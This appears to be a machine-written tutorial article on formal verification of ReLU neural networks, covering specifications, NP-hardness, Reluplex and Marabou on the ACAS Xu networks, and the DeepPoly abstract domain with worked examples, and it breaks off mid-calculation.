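# Formal verification of neural networks: Reluplex, DeepPoly, and the dependence of abstraction on the verifier

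## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, or to find an input on which it does not. It grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small factorial routine always stops with the right answer.

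A proof can compare a factorial routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a cat. That is usually why people train a network for the task. Verifiers therefore check narrower properties. For example, they might check that a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" when it is slightly darker, or that a collision-avoidance network does not report a clear path when another aircraft is coming head-on. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of this kind for a family of prototype networks for unmanned aircraft, and those networks have served as a test case ever since.

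### The network

A feed-forward ReLU network passes numbers through a sequence of layers without loops. Each layer first applies an affine map, in which every neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant called its bias. The layer then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz and colleagues write each layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i holds the weights and B_i holds the biases. The output layer commonly omits the ReLU. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* when its input is negative.

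A network of four ReLUs is enough to work through most of the ideas by hand. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) used the following one in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* to introduce DeepPoly, a method for bounding a network's outputs. They treat the network as a classifier for two-pixel images.

| Step | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x1, between −1 and 1 | x2, between −1 and 1 |
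| Affine | x3 = x1 + x2 | x4 = x1 − x2 |
| ReLU | x5 = ReLU(x3) | x6 = ReLU(x4) |
| Affine | x7 = x5 + x6 | x8 = x5 − x6 |
| ReLU | x9 = ReLU(x7) | x10 = ReLU(x8) |
| Output | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 | x12 = x10 |

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, the first ReLUs give x5 = 1.5 and x6 = 0.5. Then x7 = 2 and x8 = 1, and the outputs are x11 = 4 and x12 = 1. The first output is larger, so the image gets the first label.

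### Testing and proving

That calculation tests one point of the input square, and no finite number of tests can cover the infinitely many others. Rounding the inputs to a few allowed values does not help much on a realistic problem. As Singh and colleagues point out, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel gives 2^784 possible images, or roughly 10^236. The developers of the aircraft system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to rule out faults in networks whose inputs vary continuously.

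Smarter testing searches for failures instead of sampling inputs at random. In this literature, an *attack* is usually a search that follows the network's gradients towards an input that breaks the property. Attacks find many real faults, but a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. SoundnessBench, a benchmark that appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), contains deliberately planted violations that standard attacks struggle to find. Every property in it is therefore false, and a tool that reports one as proved probably has a bug.

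### Specifications and counterexamples

A *specification*, or property, has two parts. A condition P says which inputs matter, and a condition Q says what the outputs must then satisfy. For a network N the whole claim reads:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(N(x)).

The most-studied example is *local robustness*, which concerns small changes to one image that the network classifies correctly. If each pixel can change by at most δ, the allowed images form an L-infinity ball, so named because the L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. P is the condition that x lies in the ball, and Q is the condition that the label stays the same. This distance is attractive partly because it makes P a set of linear inequalities, two per pixel. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, notes that Euclidean distance does not do this, and that problems with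 non-linear constraints tend to be harder.

A safety rule for a controller has the same form, and engineers choose its region by thinking about the situation. Each of Katz and colleagues' aircraft networks takes five measurements and scores five pieces of advice, with the lowest score being the best. One of their rules covers an intruder directly ahead and approaching. P holds when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, its bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its heading is at least 3.10 radians relative to the aircraft's own (nearly opposite), and the speeds are at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Q requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score.

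A proof that a network meets a specification is only as useful as the specification. Another of their rules said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. The rule failed on 35 networks, but on reflection the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks lean towards repeating their previous advice. Albarghouthi is among those who think that writing specifications is harder than checking them.

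Verifiers usually negate the "for all" claim and look for a *counterexample*, an input x such that P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) fails. The network and the negated specification together form a *verification query*, which is SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does. UNSAT therefore means that the property holds. For a digit classifier to keep the label "7", its output for 7 must exceed the other nine outputs. A counterexample needs only one of those nine to match or exceed it, so the query can be split into nine simpler ones and is SAT if any of them is. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools in the competition read the network from an ONNX file and the specification from a VNNLIB file.

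### Two queries by hand

On the example network, Query A asks whether x11 is always greater than x12, which would give every image in the square the same label. A counterexample would need x11 ≤ x12. Subtracting the outputs gives

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

A ReLU never produces a negative number, so the difference is never below 1, and it equals 1 when both pixels are 0. So Query A has no counterexample, and the property is true. This argument does not use the limits on x1 and x2.

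Query B asks whether x7 is always at most 2.5. x7 is a neuron inside the network, but we can treat it as the output by cutting the network off there. No terms cancel here, so the direct way to answer the query is to go through the possible states of the first two ReLUs.

| x5 | x6 | x7 equals | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
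| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 2, so this property also holds, with a margin of 0.5. Query B is more instructive because x5 and x6 can each reach 2, but not at the same time. x5 is 2 only when both pixels are 1, which makes x6 0. Adding their separate maxima gives an upper bound of 4, which is too high to answer the query.

### Soundness and completeness

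A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or "violated"; an incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". Published definitions differ slightly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes the correctness of "violated" answers in completeness and treats stopping in finite time as a separate requirement. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead includes the requirement that counterexamples be genuine in soundness. These differences don't matter for a verifier that always stops and is both sound and complete, because it always gives the right answer under every definition.

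The table below assumes unlimited time, and a verifier that runs the network on each counterexample before reporting it.

| Kind of verifier | Answer if the property is true | Answer if the property is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | proved | violated |
| Sound but incomplete | proved or unknown | violated or unknown |
| Attack only | unknown | violated or unknown |
| Unsound | proved or unknown | violated, unknown or (wrongly) proved |

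An incomplete verifier can still be sound. Suppose a method can show only that x7 is at most 4. That bound is correct and proves that x7 never exceeds 5, but it leaves Query B at "unknown". Many incomplete methods, including DeepPoly, compute a region that is certain to contain every possible output and check whether the whole region is acceptable. If it is, every real output is acceptable too. If it is not, the real outputs may still all be acceptable, because the unacceptable part of the region may contain none of them. Counterexamples need checking for the same reason. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes verifiers of this type that return a suspect input along with a failed bound. The suspect input may be spurious, meaning that the real network handles it correctly, which can be checked by running the network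 on it once.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding error can invalidate a guarantee proved under that assumption. A complete verifier can also run out of time, which leaves its user no better off than if it had returned "unknown".

### Why the problem is hard

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single affine function, and searching for a counterexample is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But there can be many combinations of states to check. A ReLU is *unstable* if its input can be either positive or negative over the inputs in question, and n unstable ReLUs allow up to 2^n linear cases. The example network has three unstable ReLUs, since x7 is a sum of two ReLU outputs and can never be negative. Of the eight combinations, some are impossible and others give the same function, so the input square splits into only five linear pieces.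 Each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs. If all of them were unstable, there could be up to about 2 × 10^90 linear cases.

Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid the enumeration in general, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

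The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification query. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues gave the original translation, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it. Each logical variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small pieces of network stand in for the logic:

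- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). With all three at 0 the result is 0. With one or more at 1 the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1, however many of the three are true.
- "and" becomes the sum of the clause values. With m clauses, the query demands that the sum equal m.

So far this works only if the inputs are really 0 or 1, and a network accepts fractions. Set every input to 1/2. Every literal is then worth 1/2, every clause adds up to 1.5 and passes, and the query is SAT whatever the formula was. Something has to forbid fractions. Katz and colleagues added a piece for each input that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But the value 1/2 gives 0 and slips through, and Sälzer and Lange showed that in fact every number from 0 to 1 does. Their replacement is

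ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is the distance from x to 1/2, minus 1/2. It equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the query demands that it be 0 for every input. Now a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and a fast complete verifier would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. The original argument used the counterexample as the certificate, but did not show that it could be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of ReLU states, which can be checked with a linear program. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, whatever the size of the rest of the network. It remains NP-hard even when the network has only one hidden layer and a single output.

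Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Users care whether the property holds for every input, which is the complementary problem and is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) explains. In practice, anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network once on the counterexample, but a "proved" answer covers infinitely many inputs and has no such quick check.

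Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that verification can remain hard after a little random noise is added to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that stays polynomial for every starting network, even with a single hidden layer. The difficulty in worst-case results like these therefore does not come entirely from weights that line up too neatly to occur in practice. The theorem still concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Only experiments can settle how often hard cases occur.

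### Two meanings of "abstraction"

Much of the work on reducing the computation needed for verification is called abstraction, a word that covers two different things. A *set abstraction*, or abstract domain, keeps the network unchanged and encloses the possible values of its neurons in a shape that is easy to compute with, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. A rule called an *abstract transformer* computes a new shape after each operation that still contains every value that could occur. A *network abstraction* replaces the network with a smaller one whose outputs bound those of the original. In the example network, one could replace the neurons x5 and x6 with the single neuron ReLU(x1 + 1), whose value is at least x7 everywhere in the input square. Its maximum is 2, so the smaller network is enough to prove Query B. With either kind of abstraction, a proof for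 the simplified version also holds for the original, but an apparent violation may be caused by the simplification.

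## How does Reluplex settle a property exactly?

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, works on the network itself and needs neither kind of abstraction. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It searches for a counterexample without first deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and splits the problem into cases only for ReLUs whose constraints it repeatedly has to repair. The obvious exact method would instead solve a separate linear program for every combination of ReLU states.

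### The simplex method

Simplex is best known for maximising a quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints. A verifier needs only the method's first phase, which either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or shows that none exist.

The constraints are equations between variables, plus a lower and an upper bound (possibly infinite) for each variable. To put an inequality such as x + y ≤ 3 into this form, one adds a variable s = x + y and requires s ≤ 3.

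The *tableau* is the list of equations, arranged so that each has a single variable on its left side. The variables on the left are *basic* and the rest are *non-basic*. The algorithm also keeps a current value for every variable, starting with 0. These values always satisfy the equations, but they may violate the bounds. Two operations move the search along:

- An *update* changes the value of one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
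- A *pivot* rearranges an equation so that a basic and a non-basic variable trade places, and substitutes the result into the other equations. It doesn't change any values.

The algorithm cannot change a basic variable directly, because an equation determines its value. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the algorithm pivots it with a non-basic variable that has room to move in the right direction, and then updates it to a permitted value. This may push another variable out of bounds, which the algorithm then corrects in the same way. The answer is SAT once every variable is within its bounds. It is UNSAT if a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable on the right side of its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it.

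One case of Query B shows how a search for a counterexample fails. If the first two ReLUs of the example network are both active, then x7 = 2·x1, with x1 between −1 and 1. A counterexample must have x7 above 2.5, so we can set the lower bound of x7 to 2.5. The starting value of x7 is 0, which is too low. Pivoting gives x1 = x7/2, so raising x7 to 2.5 raises x1 to 1.25, above its upper bound of 1. The algorithm can reduce x1 only by lowering x7, which is already at its lower bound, so this case is UNSAT.

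### Adding ReLUs

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables. The *backward* variable b is the ReLU's input and appears in the equations for the previous layer. The *forward* variable f is its output and appears in the equations for the next layer. The requirement f = max(0, b) is not linear, so it stays outside the tableau. During the search, b and f may temporarily violate this requirement, just as a variable may be out of bounds. Katz and colleagues add five rules to handle the ReLU requirement.

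| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update-b | b and f disagree, b is non-basic and f is at least 0 | sets b to the value of f |
| Update-f | b and f disagree and f is non-basic | sets f to max(0, b) |
| PivotForRelu | b or f is basic | makes it non-basic, so that an update can follow |
| ReluSplit | the bounds on b allow both signs | creates one case with b ≥ 0 and another with b ≤ 0 |
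| ReluSuccess | every variable is within bounds and every pair agrees | answers SAT |

Their worked example is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and one output y. They describe it as a network that returns its input unchanged. The equations they print actually add the two ReLUs, which gives the absolute value of x, but this makes no difference for the inputs in the example. The query asks whether some x in [0, 1] gives a y in [0.5, 1]. The starting tableau is

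a1 = b1 − x

a2 = b2 + x

a3 = y − f1 − f2

The lower and upper bounds of the extra variables a1, a2 and a3 are both 0, so any solution must satisfy b1 = x, b2 = −x and y = f1 + f2. The forward variables f1 and f2 must be at least 0, and the backward variables b1 and b2 have no bounds. Reluplex repairs violated bounds before it repairs violated ReLU constraints.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | What is still wrong |
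|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is 0.5 |
| Pivot a3 with f1, then set a3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b1 and f1 disagree |
| Apply Update-b to the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a1 is 0.5 |
| Pivot a1 with x, then set a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a2 is 0.5 |
| Pivot a2 with b2, then set a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

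The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5. The search worked backwards from the required output to an input that produces it, without having to decide whether either ReLU was active. A solver that split on both ReLUs at the start might have had to consider as many as four cases.

### Splitting, bounds and conflicts

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that repairing a ReLU can break a linear constraint, and repairing that constraint can break the ReLU again. The search can escape such a loop only by splitting. Katz and colleagues' program counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold they chose because it worked well in practice.

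Tighter bounds make many splits unnecessary. Suppose that a row of the tableau says that a variable equals a sum of terms c_j·x_j, and that each x_j lies between l_j and u_j. Then the variable is at least

(sum of c_j·l_j over the positive c_j) + (sum of c_j·u_j over the negative c_j),

and swapping l and u gives an upper bound. If the new bound is tighter than the old one, Reluplex keeps it and may derive further bounds from it. A positive lower bound on b or f means that the ReLU must be active, and a negative upper bound on b means that it must be inactive. In either case the ReLU no longer needs a split.

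This is enough to prove Query B without any splits:

1. The inputs are at most 1 in size, so x3 and x4 are at most 2, and therefore x5 and x6 are too.
2. A counterexample needs x7 ≥ 2.5. Since x5 = x7 − x6, x5 must be at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The same argument applies to x6.
3. Both ReLUs must therefore be active, and simplex has already ruled out that case.

Adding the maxima of x5 and x6 gave a bound of 4, which was too weak to prove the property. Here, the negated property supplies another bound, which Reluplex can propagate backwards through the network.

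On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, all the others became fixed. Tightening bounds takes time, so their program does a little tightening after every pivot and goes through the whole tableau only once every few thousand pivots.

When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case has no solution, and the solver can undo a split. *Conflict analysis*, a technique from general-purpose logic solvers, determines how many splits to undo. For example, if the solver is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that was already unavoidable after split 5, it can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together, without trying their other branches.

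### Why the method is complete

No step of Reluplex can discard a real counterexample. Pivots leave the solutions of the equations unchanged, and bound tightening removes only values that no solution can have. A split places every solution in at least one of its two cases. So if every case is UNSAT, no counterexample exists. A SAT result is also correct, because ReluSuccess requires values that satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU.

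Completeness also requires the search to end. Splitting on every undecided ReLU at the start guarantees this, because it leaves a finite number of linear programs, and known rules for choosing pivots ensure that simplex stops on each one. The strategy that Katz and colleagues use also ends, because it repairs each ReLU only a limited number of times before a split makes it linear, and there are finitely many ReLUs. Both arguments assume exact arithmetic, but the program uses faster floating-point arithmetic.

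### The aircraft networks

The networks in the 2017 study came from an early prototype of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system had stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table with less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

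Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers. Four were SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which here combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for linear arithmetic. The fifth, Gurobi, is a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. The researchers arbitrarily chose two of the networks and wrote eight queries to check whether a certain output could reach a certain value. The time limit was four hours.

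| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was fast when it did not have to split into cases and ran out of time whenever it did. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison only tested how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that none exist. The Gurobi encoding also used a single very large constant where it could have used tight bounds on each neuron, which probably slowed it down. In later tests by Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, a mixed-integer encoding that started from good bounds solved 673 of 990 queries, while a search that combined linear programs with splits solved 463.

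The main experiment tested ten properties. The times below are totals over all the networks with the result shown.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 8 minutes for the proof, 23 hours for the violations |
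| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: same rule | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
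| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a narrower region than property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The tests covered 171 pairs of a network and a property. Reluplex proved the property for 130 pairs, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. The reported times add up to about ten days.

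Katz and colleagues tested property 2 only on the 36 networks for aircraft whose previous advice was a turn. They accepted the 35 violations they found because the networks tend to repeat that advice. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network did not match the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already suggested this mismatch, and the plan was to retrain the network.

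Reluplex split much less often than it would in the worst case. Property 8 needed the deepest nesting, with 69 splits open at once out of a possible 300. Even so, the 41 proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits in total.

Larger input regions tended to take longer. Properties 3 and 4, which cover distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and narrow ranges of angle, took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network. Property 7, which covers every angle and every distance up to 60,760 feet, timed out. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five points on one network. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and about four hours when each could change by 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network in the same query, but this worked only on small networks.

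### From Reluplex to Marabou

The 2017 program was a proof of concept built on a modified open-source linear programming solver. Its successor, Marabou, came out in 2019. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Marabou as a from-scratch implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. It could handle ReLUs and maximum functions but made little use of the network's layered structure.

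Version 2.0 still splits into cases, but by default it replaces Reluplex's repairs between splits with DeepSoI, a procedure that Wu, Zeljić and colleagues had introduced in 2022. DeepSoI measures each ReLU's error as the smaller of f − b and f. The difference f − b is 0 when the pair behaves like an active ReLU, and f is 0 when it behaves like an inactive one. In the third row of the worked example, b1 = 0 and f1 = 0.5, so the error is 0.5.

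The total error is hard to minimise directly, so DeepSoI picks one of the two expressions for each ReLU. This makes the total linear, and a linear solver such as simplex can then minimise it. Next, DeepSoI switches the expression for one randomly chosen ReLU and minimises again. It always keeps a switch that lowers the total, and sometimes keeps one that raises it to avoid getting stuck. If the total reaches 0, the current values are a real counterexample. After a few rejected switches (two in the published tests), the solver stops searching the current case and splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most.

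In tests on 990 queries with a one-hour limit, the same search solved 711 with DeepSoI and 463 without it. The search without DeepSoI did not use Reluplex's repairs either, so these figures do not directly compare DeepSoI with those repairs. Wu, Isac and colleagues say that DeepSoI consistently does better than Reluplex in practice.

Marabou 2.0 keeps the simplex engine and makes it faster, although users can replace it with Gurobi. Making a ReLU active means requiring f = b, and adding a new equation forces the engine to recompute the tableau. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by giving each ReLU an extra variable a = f − b from the start, so every split only changes bounds. The active case adds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the inactive case adds b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*). Avoiding the recomputation cut the engine's running time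 by more than half.

Marabou 2.0 also runs DeepPoly whenever it reaches a new case, and passes the resulting bounds to the search. It was at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 of 745 queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Marabou 2.0 came second overall in the 2023 verification competition, and first among the tools that ran without GPUs.

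### Work in 2025 and 2026

A few researchers still use Reluplex itself. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the final, fully connected layers of a small digit classifier. For an image of a 6, Reluplex proved that the label could not change when each input to those layers varied by up to 0.2. When the limit was 0.3, it found a variation that changed the label to 5. Those inputs are features extracted by the earlier layers, so the proof does not directly show how much the pixels can vary without changing the label.

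Most of the recent work builds on Marabou and extends the older idea of learning from conflicts. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the impossible combinations of ReLU states that Marabou finds and reuse them in later queries on the same network. A saved conflict remains valid for any stricter query. In Query B, for instance, x5 and x6 cannot both be active if x7 is at least 2.5, so they also cannot both be active if x7 has to be at least 2.7 or if the inputs come from a smaller square. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time on 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In a search for the largest safe change to each of 1,000 digit images, it raised the number solved within the time limit from 160 to 185.

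*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to a modern SAT solver, a program that searches over true-or-false choices. The SAT solver chooses the ReLU states, and Marabou checks whether they are possible. If they are not, PICID identifies the choices responsible and rules out that combination for the rest of the search. On the 180 ACAS Xu queries in the tests, with a limit of 90 minutes each, a version of Marabou that records proofs solved 127, PICID solved 137, and PICID running on 16 processor cores solved 155. NeuralSAT, a verifier that makes heavy use of fast but incomplete bounding methods, solved all 180. In preliminary tests, the general-purpose SMT solver cvc5, the successor to CVC4, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours.

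## How does DeepPoly bound a network's outputs in one pass?

DeepPoly works through the network once, from the inputs to the outputs, without searching for a counterexample. For each neuron, it computes a range that contains every value the neuron can take. The simplest method of this kind is interval arithmetic, and DeepPoly is easiest to understand as a way of fixing that method's main weakness.

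### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is the set abstraction that uses boxes. It computes each neuron's lower and upper limits from the limits of the previous layer's neurons. For a weighted sum, it uses the same formula that Reluplex applies to the rows of its tableau. A ReLU's output never decreases when its input increases, so applying the ReLU to the input's two limits gives the output's limits.

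On the example network, x3 and x4 lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic then gives x7 an upper limit of 4, which was too weak to prove Query B. The same method bounds the output x11 between 1 and 7, although its true maximum is 5.

The error arises because a box cannot represent how x5 and x6 depend on each other. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 for inputs between 0 and 1.

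### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons. It represents each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of *noise symbols*, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a noise symbol, so its effects can cancel when the network adds or subtracts the neurons' values. In the network that computes x + (−x), all the terms cancel and the result is exactly 0.

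Affine layers cause no loss of precision in a zonotope, but unstable ReLUs do. AI2, which Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, was the first neural network verifier to use zonotopes. It handled ReLUs with a general-purpose rule that was slow and imprecise. Later that year Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced DeepZ, which has a rule designed for ReLUs. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, DeepZ sets the output to

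λ·z + μ + μ·e, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)),

where e is a new noise symbol. On a graph of output against input, this is a parallelogram around the bent line of the ReLU. No other parallelogram that a zonotope can use here has a smaller area.

In the example network, let e1 and e2 stand for the two pixels. Both λ and μ are 0.5 for the first two ReLUs, which gives

x5 = 0.5·(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

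x6 = 0.5·(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

x7 = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4.

The second pixel cancels out, so the upper bound on x7 falls from 4 to 3. But the lower bound is now −1, because the bottom edge of the parallelogram goes below zero. A verifier using this range would treat x9 as an unstable ReLU, although x7 is never negative.

### The DeepPoly domain

The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle. Its sides lie on the line y = 0, the line y = z and the *chord*, the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. A zonotope cannot represent this triangle because a zonotope's opposite sides must be parallel. General polyhedra can represent it, since they allow any set of linear inequalities, but they require a lot of computation. Albarghouthi notes that finding a single neuron's limits then requires solving a linear program, and that the number of inequalities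 can grow exponentially.

DeepPoly uses a restricted kind of polyhedron. Singh and colleagues number the neurons in the order in which the network computes them, and store four things for each neuron x_i:

- a lower linear bound, x_i ≥ v + (sum of w_j·x_j), which may mention only earlier neurons
- an upper linear bound of the same form
- a number l_i that x_i never goes below
- a number u_i that x_i never goes above.

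A network with n neurons therefore has 2n linear bounds, however deep it is. The linear bounds preserve the dependence between neurons, and the numeric bounds make it quick to check whether a ReLU is stable.

For an affine neuron, both linear bounds are the neuron's own formula, so nothing is lost. For a ReLU y = max(0, z) with z between l and u, there are three cases:

| Range of z | Lower linear bound | Upper linear bound |
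|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 (inactive) | y ≥ 0 | y ≤ 0 |
| l ≥ 0 (active) | y ≥ z | y ≤ z |
| l < 0 < u (unstable) | y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z | y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l) |

The upper bound in the unstable case is the chord. It is valid because the graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so a line segment between two of its points never passes below it.

DeepPoly allows only one lower bound, so it has to drop one side of the triangle. It chooses the line that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper bounds. With y ≥ 0 the area is u·(u − l)/2, and with y ≥ z it is −l·(u − l)/2. So DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l, and y ≥ z otherwise. For example, if z lies between −1 and 3, the areas are 6 and 2, and DeepPoly picks y ≥ z, which fits better because the ReLU is active over most of that range.

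Singh and colleagues also give rules for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and for max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. Convolutional layers need no special rule because they are affine.

### Back-substitution

The remaining step is to find the numbers l and u for affine neurons, which DeepPoly does by *back-substitution*. It replaces each neuron in the formula with that neuron's linear bounds, simplifies, and repeats until only the inputs remain. It then inserts the inputs' numeric ranges. Inserting the previous layer's numeric ranges instead would give the same result as interval arithmetic.

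The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which bound DeepPoly substitutes for the neuron. To compute an upper limit, DeepPoly substitutes the upper bound if the coefficient is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. To compute a lower limit, it does the reverse.

In the example network, x3 and x4 both lie between −2 and 2. The two candidate areas are equal, and in a tie DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower bound. The chord gives x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1. The upper limit of x7 follows:

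1. x7 = x5 + x6
2. x7 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1) = 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2
3. x7 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2
4. x7 ≤ 3, since x1 is at most 1.

The second pixel cancels in step 3, as it did in the zonotope. The lower limit is 0, because x5 and x6 both have a lower bound of 0. The next ReLU, x9, is therefore always active, so DeepPoly sets x9 = x7 with no loss of precision.

For x8 = x5 − x6, the negative sign matters. The upper limit uses the upper bound of x5 and the lower bound of x6, which gives x8 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 ≤ 2. By the same method x8 is at least −2, so x10 is unstable and x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1. The upper limit of x11 can now be traced back through the whole network:

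1. x11 = x9 + x10 + 1
2. x11 ≤ x7 + (0.5·x8 + 1) + 1 = x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2
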